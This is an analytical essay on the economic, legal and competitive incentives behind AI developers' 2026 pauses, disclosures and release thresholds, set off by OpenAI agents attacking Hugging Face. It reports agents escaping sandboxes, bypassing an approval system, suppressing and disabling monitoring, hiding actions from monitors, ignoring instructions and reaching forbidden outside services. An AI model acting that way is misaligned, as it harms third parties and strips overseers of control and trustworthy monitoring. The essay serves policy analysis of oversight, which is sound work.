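*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as a violation, 80 of them would cost $200,000. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counted as a violation, the total would be $1.75 million. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's sales were about $70 billion a year, which is about $1.75 million every 13 minutes.

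The claim that OpenAI misled people could be worth far more. If the court counted one violation for each customer who received a false assurance, a million such customers could bring penalties of up to $2.5 billion. That number of customers is invented, and Bonta would have to prove that the assurances were false. But the calculation suggests that OpenAI's largest financial risk may come from what it told people about its tests, with the intrusion serving mainly as evidence. A developer could reduce that risk by testing more safely or by promising less, and promising less would cost less.

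Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Surrendering profits reduces *G*, on the other side of the inequality, and leaves *s* unchanged. In the example, the developer would stop if it expected to lose more than $175 million of its $200 million gain. Nobody needs to estimate the harm, but it is difficult to work out which profits came from careless testing, since most of a model's earnings would probably have been the same with better monitoring.

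An order requiring OpenAI to change its practices might cost the company more than the penalties, particularly if it delayed a major model. The order would also do more to protect third parties, who gain little from penalties that OpenAI pays to the state.

Headlines about the number of states suing OpenAI exaggerate the cost of intrusions. The Daily Caller News Foundation counts a dozen states, including California, but at least eight others are suing over ChatGPT itself, alleging among other things that it hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice. Those cases may well be more expensive for OpenAI, since they involve injured people and a product it sells, but they give it no particular reason to contain its research agents.

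### What Anthropic told its investors

Besides what it pays victims and governments, a developer can lose an amount *K* because customers leave or investors lose confidence. It then continues if *G* > *p* × (*s* × *H* + *K*). In the invented example, a *K* above $1.75 billion would make the developer stop, even though it still paid only 5 percent of the harm. For a company with $70 billion in yearly sales, $1.75 billion is 2.5 percent of that total. Reputational damage could therefore deter a developer where the law so far does not, if an intrusion drove away even a few percent of its business.

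In its IPO filing, Anthropic lists gaining access to third parties' systems among the ways its models could depart from what a user intended. It cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results from autonomous AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also warns that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand, business and financial results, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

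Some of Anthropic's warnings suggest that the risk could grow. The company says that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that misaligned behaviour in this internal work could lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at hiding what they are doing. It also says that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

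The length of these warnings is not very informative. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Investors can sue over dangers that a company failed to mention. Anthropic's list also includes chip supply, cloud providers and a dispute with the Pentagon, which the company says could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers consider intrusions a serious enough risk to mention, but readers can learn little from it about how much weight managers give that risk when they decide how much to spend on containment.

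thezvi reads the filing as an effort to sound like a normal company, and thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He may be right. A company that is trying to sell shares has an obvious reason not to promise that it will give up profits.

Going public could make *K* larger, because a listed company's share price can fall as soon as bad news arrives. CBS News reports that investors expect Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion. If an intrusion reduced a $1 trillion valuation by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $10 billion, twice the total damage in the invented example. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls rogue models a real investment risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. He expects legal liability and tighter regulation to be part of that risk.

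But investors also punish slow growth. According to thezvi, prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4 percent when its third-quarter results came out, which would be $40 billion at a value of $1 trillion. If investors react that strongly to a disappointing quarter, managers may worry more about delaying a product than about an intrusion that might never happen. The share price gives managers a reason to be careful only to the extent that investors can tell careful developers from careless ones before something goes wrong.

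### Sales after the intrusions

OpenAI's reported revenue grew. In August, The Business Times reported that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). On September 29, Axios put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, which would be a rise of up to 75 percent in less than seven weeks.

The rise is poor evidence about the effect of the Hugging Face attack. The September figure came from unnamed sources, and the two reports may not have measured the same thing. Both appeared after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so they don't provide a clean comparison of before and after. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, which probably attracted many customers regardless of the attack. If sales would have reached $75 billion without the attack, it cost OpenAI $5 billion a year, but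 the press reports would still show only growth.

The figures can rule out a mass departure of customers but not a loss of a few percent. In the invented example, a loss of 2.5 percent was enough to change the developer's decision.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it disclosed intrusions nine days after OpenAI did. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and, according to thezvi, $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150 percent to 45 percent. The slowdown coincided with the disclosures, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused it.

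thezvi points to better explanations, including disappointing models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data with its Fable models, and strong competition from Astra, and also mentions claims that sales are seasonal. OpenAI had the larger and more damaging intrusion, yet it seems to have done better over the summer. Buyers apparently cared more about which model worked best than about which developer had lost control of its agents. That conclusion is tentative because there are only two companies to compare and so much else changed, but it's hard to find any sign in these figures that customers punished either of them.

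One reason may be that the customers were not the victims. A company buying a programming agent wants to know whether the agent will damage the company's systems, and an attack on an outsider during a test with safeguards switched off is weak evidence of that. Intrusions by agents that customers are using might hurt sales more. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that two xAI agents made 31 attempts in five days to reach applications on its employees' accounts, although one employee had told an agent four times not to act on its own. NewCore has an interest in publicising such cases, but buyers would have reason to worry about agents that act this way against the company using them.

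### Whether alarming incidents sell models

Even if the Hugging Face attack was not a marketing stunt, a developer could benefit from an incident it never wanted, because the incident might make its models look powerful.

An intrusion probably does little to attract customers, because they can already learn from published tests that a model is good at hacking. It does show them that the developer could not control the model, which is bad news for anyone planning to connect it to their own network. OpenAI advertises how rarely its newer models leave their authorised scope, which suggests that it thinks customers care about this.

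Investors own part of a developer's gains and bear little of the harm its models cause. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. If investors see a model's danger mainly as a sign of how advanced the technology is, an alarming incident could make its developer more attractive to them. There is no public evidence that this happened after July, and investors also have to consider lawsuits and regulation.

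How people describe an incident affects who gets the blame. Bonta complains that public reporting and OpenAI's statements have evoked science fiction about rogue AI. A story about a model too clever for its creators is more flattering to OpenAI than one about shared passwords and an alert that staff decided not to act on. But OpenAI itself published most of the unflattering details in its August technical report, which a company trying to promote only the flattering story would be unlikely to do.

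The incidents that OpenAI didn't publicise are even stronger evidence against the advertising theory. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article based on NBC News, reports that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. If incidents were good advertising, OpenAI would have had a reason to announce them all. It may have thought the others too minor to mention, but that would also suggest that it saw no benefit in frightening people.

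### Whether fear of publicity delays disclosure

A developer that discovers an intrusion has to choose between announcing it and hoping that nobody finds out. Suppose announcing it would cost $100 million and being caught concealing it would cost $400 million. A developer that considers only money will announce the intrusion if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. Fear of bad publicity can therefore speed up disclosure or prevent it, depending mostly on how likely exposure seems.

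That chance depends heavily on the victim. Because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, staying silent would have been extremely risky for OpenAI once it knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI was right to make a prompt announcement, but this is weak evidence of how it behaves when a victim has noticed nothing.

Less visible attacks took longer to become known. One that LASST lists in its complaint, a May attack on RubyGems, a public store of software packages for the Ruby programming language, became known only after July. OpenAI itself may not have known about the attack, since its monitoring missed much of what its agents did that spring, so the delay doesn't prove concealment. Fear of publicity could also lead a developer to avoid looking closely at its agents' records, which would let it honestly report very few intrusions. This is perhaps a worse result than deliberate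 silence about intrusions it knows of.

The lawsuits may also discourage candour. LASST quotes OpenAI's own account of the test, and Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. These publications were useful to other developers and the public, but they also gave OpenAI's opponents material for a case against it, so a cautious company lawyer might well advise publishing less next time.

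Bonta says this is already happening. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to provide details about all the incidents it knows of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. These accounts could both be accurate if OpenAI has been open about the publicly known incident and guarded about the rest.

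Courts and regulators could reduce this problem by punishing concealed intrusions much more harshly than promptly reported ones. If being caught cost $1 billion in the earlier example, the developer would announce the intrusion whenever the chance of exposure was above 10 percent. Courts and regulators could also lower the penalty for developers that report their own intrusions. That would encourage disclosure but also reduce what developers pay for an intrusion, so the lower penalty should probably depend on the developer compensating the victim.

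Disclosures by competitors also make an announcement less damaging. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported intrusions, Pusateri could describe the problem as one that every major lab shares. A developer that reports a new intrusion can expect less outrage than OpenAI met in July. The milder reaction makes it easier for developers to be honest about intrusions, but it also makes bad publicity a weaker reason to prevent them.

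## Competition and the decision to stop or go on

The fourth premise is that a developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back in 2026, even though the simplest theory behind this premise implies that no developer would stop first. They did so for weeks at a time, kept most of their business running, and decided for themselves when they had done enough. Competition seems to limit how long and how completely developers stop more than it deters them from stopping at all.

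### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers discover that their models can escape from test environments. Each can either pause until it fixes the problem or continue. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything a developer cares about, including its own share of any harm.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 3 each | Developer 0, rival 4 |
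| **Developer continues** | Developer 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

If the rival pauses, the developer gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the developer gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better in both cases, so both developers continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty larger than 1 for continuing reverses the result. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer that continues gets 2.5 if its rival pauses and −0.5 if its rival continues, so pausing is better in both cases. The penalty can only be applied to developers who are caught continuing, so if a regulator catches only half of them, it has to be larger than 2.

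Developers also face this choice more than once, which can make a penalty unnecessary. Suppose both pause in every round until one of them resumes, after which neither ever pauses again. The developer that resumes first gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction *w* of the one before, the later losses add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which is more than the gain when *w* is above one third. So even fairly impatient developers could keep a pause going, provided that each can see what the other is doing and neither expects to win the race in the current round.

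If the payoff for continuing alone were 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers and officials turned against a company that did so, each developer would prefer to pause as long as it expected the other to pause too. A believable promise from each would then be enough for both to pause. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise achieves nothing, because continuing is worth 1 more whether or not the rival keeps its word.

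### More rivals, and what they know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses how much care to take. More care slows the team down but makes a disaster less likely if that team wins. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. Greater hostility between the teams can also make a disaster more likely.

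They also found, more surprisingly, that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. A team that can't tell where it stands has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is slightly behind and might get in front by taking a little less care.

AI developers in 2026 know roughly how they compare with one another, because they publish benchmark scores and can buy access to one another's products. In the model, this kind of information is dangerous. But to maintain a joint pause, developers would need to know whether a rival is still training, which is much harder to see from outside.

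The model probably overstates the pressure on today's developers, because it assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overtaken one another repeatedly, and a company that falls a month behind can still sell its models. The assumption would become more realistic if AI systems sped up their own development enough that a small lead kept growing.

Agreements are also more likely to fail when there are more rivals. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent with two developers and 59 percent with five.

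### Giving defenders a head start

Besides deciding whether to stop or go on, a developer can choose when to release a model. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study when a developer should release a model that helps both attackers and defenders. The developer first chooses a release policy, and then a defender and an adversary compete over flaws in software. The adversary has to discover a flaw and build an attack, while the defender has to discover the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

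Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with some probability, so a step with a success rate of one in four takes four weeks on average. The paper's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview imply that an adversary needs about 7 weeks to build a working attack and a defender about 10 weeks to ship a patch. Users take roughly nine more weeks to install it. If the adversary has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, building the attack takes nearly 12 weeks, and the patch comes out first. (These are averages for a single flaw and ignore attacks that an adversary works out from the patch.)

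The defender gains from having a better model than the adversary, however capable the two models are, so giving both sides a better model does little for the defender. In the paper's calculations, moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's welfare almost unchanged.

The developer's payoff is *U* = *u* − *c* × *ℓ*, where *u* is the defender's welfare, *c* is the cost of holding the model back for a week, and *ℓ* is the number of weeks the developer withholds it from the adversary. Neither a public release nor an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides, gives the defender a head start. A public release has no delay cost, while an embargo has the highest.

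For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best policy is to give defenders the model 24 weeks before the public. Compared with an immediate public release, this improves the defender's welfare by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from one week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. Subtracting 0.05 for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total, leaves the developer with a net gain of 2.28.

There is little reason to trust the 24-week figure. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what delay costs a developer, and chose a value of 0.05 from a range they tried. They took the success rates from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. Their general advice to give defenders early access is more reliable. When they varied the success rates at random, that policy remained the best in 80 to 95 percent of the trials for each new model. Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing,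 and OpenAI later limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before extending access to other defenders.

The developer in this model is unusually public-spirited because it counts every benefit to the defender as its own. If it counted only a third, the 24-week head start would bring it a benefit of 1.16 and a loss of 1.2, so it would choose a shorter head start or none. As with the developer's share of harm in the third premise, its private decision can fall short of the best one for everyone, as the paper acknowledges.

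The model also contains only one developer and leaves competition to future work. Rivalry would probably shorten the head start. If a competitor released an equally good AI model to everyone after eight weeks, the remaining 16 weeks of a 24-week head start would protect nobody but still cost the developer money, so the developer would do better to release by then. The earliest release by any developer would, in effect, limit how long the others hold back their models.

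Early access can't prevent the kind of intrusion that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, because that approach is based on the assumption that the developer itself causes no harm. The agents involved were being tested inside the developers' own operations, where a release policy does not apply. To prevent such intrusions, a developer has to change or stop its own training and testing.

### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

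OpenAI had already paused one model before it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. In a July 20 post, OpenAI said that a model that worked for long periods had bypassed an approval system through steps that each looked acceptable. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to check whole sequences of actions.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a loss to research, but OpenAI lost no sales because it had never intended to release the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, stayed on sale with its usual safeguards.

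OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters when those models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the other work case by case.

Then, on August 7, OpenAI said it was slowing parts of its work on Astra because the model might reach the company's Critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI said it would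 still release Astra eventually.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did not give the dates. It used the pause to secure its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

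Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products and other research continued during the pause. OpenAI did not announce a halt to pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It also released GPT-5.6-Cyber on August 10 while it was holding Astra back, though Axios noted that GPT-5.6-Cyber reached only OpenAI's High level of hacking ability.

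OpenAI explained the changes slightly differently to different audiences. In its post, it said they responded to two developments, the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both accounts could be true if the attack sped up work that OpenAI had already planned.

The largest run restarted on August 28, though some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI reported the restart. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it announced the delay. It had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders can't tell how much time it lost.

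The new monitoring is a more lasting expense than the pause. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing. At the $40 billion of annualised revenue that newspapers reported in August, OpenAI took in $15 million in a little over three hours, so it could easily absorb a one-off cost of that size. A competitor that does without the monitoring, however, avoids the extra 20 percent for as long as the omission has no consequences. The fourth premise therefore applies to safeguards as well as to stopping.

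### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause followed a smaller escape. On September 20, an internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post. It found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to question an outside chatbot, which its task did not allow. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours. Staff had expected it to shut down automatically, but it did not.

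A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. If that rule covered this alert, the teams missed the limit by about two hours. Detection was much better than in July, but the response was still slow.

The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August, which covered only certain RL training. The Associated Press linked the new pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites, while OpenAI's report cited the escape of September 20.

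OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment, and they found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept connections to some outside services for purposes such as logging and authentication, and that its agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services.

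These findings are good evidence that the pause was necessary, since OpenAI had already spent weeks securing the same environment in the summer. They also show that OpenAI restarted too early in August, at least if the standard was a training environment that its own models could not escape.

OpenAI changed more this time. It now trains frontier models on a stored copy of web material, with no access to the live internet. It announced the change in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, more than three weeks after training had resumed. Competitors could not have learned from this announcement in early October whether OpenAI was still pausing. Delays like that would make a joint pause hard to maintain, because nobody could tell promptly who had resumed training.

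OpenAI also chose its own conditions for restarting. Three days earlier, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as something to work towards. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that the company did not explain what those safeguards would look like.

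METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that an earlier review had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may well have been ready to restart training on October 1, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account.

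OpenAI's competitors went ahead with new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the escape, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, the day before OpenAI resumed.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents the decision as a way of meeting the company's own standards.

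OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best example of a developer giving something up, because the model was a product with a planned release. OpenAI's stated reason was the model's propensity to go out of bounds, which matters more directly to third parties than its skill. But customers don't want such a model either, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. GPT-6 Astra remained available, GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later that month. If GPT-6.2 replaced the shelved version, OpenAI was without its planned upgrade for a month or two.

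### What Anthropic and Meta held back

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

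These stops fairly directly addressed the problems Anthropic had found in its evaluations and RL tasks. Anthropic continued the rest of its training and its sales, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the disclosure.

Halting evaluations may not make outsiders safer overall. It prevents intrusions caused by the tests, but it also stops the developer from learning how dangerous its models are. If training continues in the meantime, the developer may reach its next release knowing less than it otherwise would. Moving the tests to a properly closed network would be better, provided the developer waits for the results before releasing the model.

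Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disclosed in September that the company had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Delaying a release is a smaller step than stopping training, because the developer can keep improving the model in the meantime. Meta still released other models that summer, including Muse Glimmer in August, which it can't recall because anyone can download the weights.

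### Why developers stopped without waiting for rivals

In the two-developer game, pausing alone is always against a developer's interests. OpenAI paused alone at least twice, so either it acted against its own interests or the game omits a relevant factor.

The game seems to leave out that a pause can benefit the developer. OpenAI's agents had taken administrator control of parts of the company's own systems, and an agent that can do this may spoil experiments, expose customers' data or steal the company's models. Stopping to repair the damage can then make sense even if competitors carry on, just as it makes sense for an airline to ground planes with a faulty part even though it loses money that week.

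Maintenance also explains why the stops were short. Suppose that stopping costs a developer $100 million a week, including ground lost to rivals, and that the developer pays for 5 percent of any harm. While its containment has a known flaw, the expected harm is $3 billion a week. The developer's share is $150 million, more than the cost of stopping, so it stops. After two weeks of repairs, the expected harm falls to $400 million a week and the developer's share to $20 million, so it restarts. Everyone else still faces $380 million of expected harm a week, nearly four times what stopping costs the developer.

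These numbers are invented and leave out the model's benefits to other people. Still, they show that a developer can stop voluntarily, for sincere reasons, and start again too soon. The third premise is enough to produce that result, and rivalry makes it worse by increasing what the developer loses each week it stops.

The people in charge at OpenAI may care about outsiders more than the inequality allows. The company accepted delays, spent heavily on monitoring and shelved a model, though no court or regulator had ordered it to do so. Its willingness to pause a second time, over an escape that apparently did little damage, supports this explanation. OpenAI may also have hoped to head off regulation and lawsuits. All these motives could have operated at once, and the public record is not enough to tell them apart.

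The stops delayed OpenAI by a few weeks but did no visible harm to its competitive position. Its reported revenue kept rising and Astra competed strongly with Anthropic's models, though the figures are too rough to rule out slight harm.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the fourth premise, that any pause is commercially ruinous. It is only weak evidence about the effects of a pause of six months or a year, because nobody tried one. Developers may have kept their stops short because they expected longer ones to be expensive. Axios wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging some releases but that "neither is stopping", which remained true for the rest of the year.

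Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew that commitment in February, as Axios recalled when OpenAI delayed Astra. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This comes close to a developer openly stating the fourth premise. The change also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when *Racing to the Precipice* would suggest that developers are most tempted to cut corners.

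### Calls to slow down together

By August, people at the leading companies had begun to ask for a joint slowdown. Axios noted that the companies had settled on the mild word "pacing" and had united behind a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of several developers supported. Employees have good reason to ask for coordination, because a company that slowed down alone might lose customers and influence to a less careful competitor, and the models they worried about would appear anyway.

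In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators working inside AI developers, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which is the easiest of the three to do alone because it need not slow the company down. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

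The two-developer game explains why Amodei treated the other steps differently, since they are worth taking only if rivals take them too. Amodei also wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve their own successors. If he is right, a developer's lead could soon start to grow by itself, which would put a developer that stopped alone at a greater disadvantage and make a race among careless developers more dangerous.

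The executives' statements are encouraging if the developers are in the version of the game where each would pause if it trusted the others to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would make the same statements and then continue. The developers' behaviour so far fits either game. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, in the middle of OpenAI's pause. The launch shows how little the agreement in principle required of anyone. It was not hypocritical, because the model must have been nearly finished when Amodei wrote the essay and he had not promised to hold back releases.

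There is also reason to be suspicious when leading companies call for a slowdown. A slowdown that keeps everyone in roughly the same position benefits those who are ahead, and it may spare them the cost of competing. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce also risk breaking antitrust law. Both problems suggest that a government should set the terms, or at least approve them.

Zuckerberg disagreed that the whole industry needed to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's own delay. His implied argument is that each company can hold back a model it finds unsafe, without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI's pauses and its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra partly support him.

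His argument works best for problems that a developer can find and fix in a few weeks. If a problem took a year to solve, a company that waited would fall behind as its rivals released several generations of models, and no developer has shown that it would accept this. A company's decision to delay also depends on its own judgment of what is unsafe, which can be wrong, as OpenAI's August restart showed.

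President Donald Trump objected to any slowdown. In late September, CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Earlier in September, Axios reported, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He seems to see limits on American developers as harmful to the country, and to believe that political leadership can deal with dangers as they arise.

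A more developed argument for his position is that countries face the same dilemma as companies. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States would be pausing alone. This is why Amodei's proposal ends with global cooperation. The United States and China agreed in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is a modest start, but the channel doesn't limit what either country trains.

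Trump's refusal matters for the game because developers face a penalty for continuing only if someone imposes it. Without the federal government, the remaining constraints on developers are promises, lawsuits after the fact, and their own safety policies, which can include clauses that let a developer relax its standards when a rival does.

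## Release thresholds for cyber capability

A release threshold is a developer's commitment to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, if one of its future models reaches a specified level of capability. A model that reaches the threshold can still be sold. OpenAI first applied its highest cyber threshold in 2026, to GPT-6 Astra, and began releasing the model two days after it announced the rating.

### Deciding before the money is at stake

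Promising to delay a dangerous model has a low expected cost while that model is still hypothetical. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer sees a one-in-ten chance that its next model will need new safeguards, and that waiting for them would cost $300 million. The promise to wait then has an expected cost of $30 million. If it wins $50 million of business from customers who want a careful supplier, even a developer that cares only about money will make it.

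Once the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer already has the $50 million, and keeping its promise to wait would cost it the full $300 million. It will wait only if it expects breaking the promise to cost more. If outsiders have a one-in-four chance of proving that it broke the promise, exposure would have to cost it more than $1.2 billion.

Fines are far too small to make developers keep to their release thresholds. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish the safety frameworks that contain these thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The main penalty is therefore lost trust, which depends on outsiders being able to recognise a broken promise, so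 a precise threshold is a much stronger constraint than a vague one.

Thresholds may also help employees who want to delay a launch, because they can point to a rule their executives approved instead of winning the whole argument again under a deadline.

### From a definition to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

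The developer then has to test the model, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' policies as of August 2025, lists "full capability elicitation" as a common element, meaning that testers try hard enough to avoid underestimating what the model can do. Another common element is a timetable for testing, which can cover training, the period before release and the period after it.

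Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. The score is hard to interpret because the answers may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI was concerned about this contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

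Deciding whether such results fit the definition takes judgment. The first Critical condition refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns browser software and one operating system. A developer that wanted a lower rating could have argued that these are not "many". To its credit, OpenAI chose the higher rating.

The rating then determines what safeguards the model needs. Stelling and colleagues think a framework should require a measure of control to reach a set value whenever a measure of risk does. Under a hypothetical rule of this kind, a model that can take over a well-defended server in more than 10 percent of attempts would need safeguards that block at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts to misuse it. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This standard contains no number, so outsiders can hardly check whether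 OpenAI has met it. OpenAI's senior leaders decide whether it has been met, on the advice of an internal safety group.

### What the developers have promised

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model rated High, and for one rated Critical it needs them during development too. The 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate.

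OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No known intrusion in 2026 came close to that. OpenAI designed its thresholds to prevent catastrophes, so a developer could comply with them fully while its agents repeatedly broke into companies.

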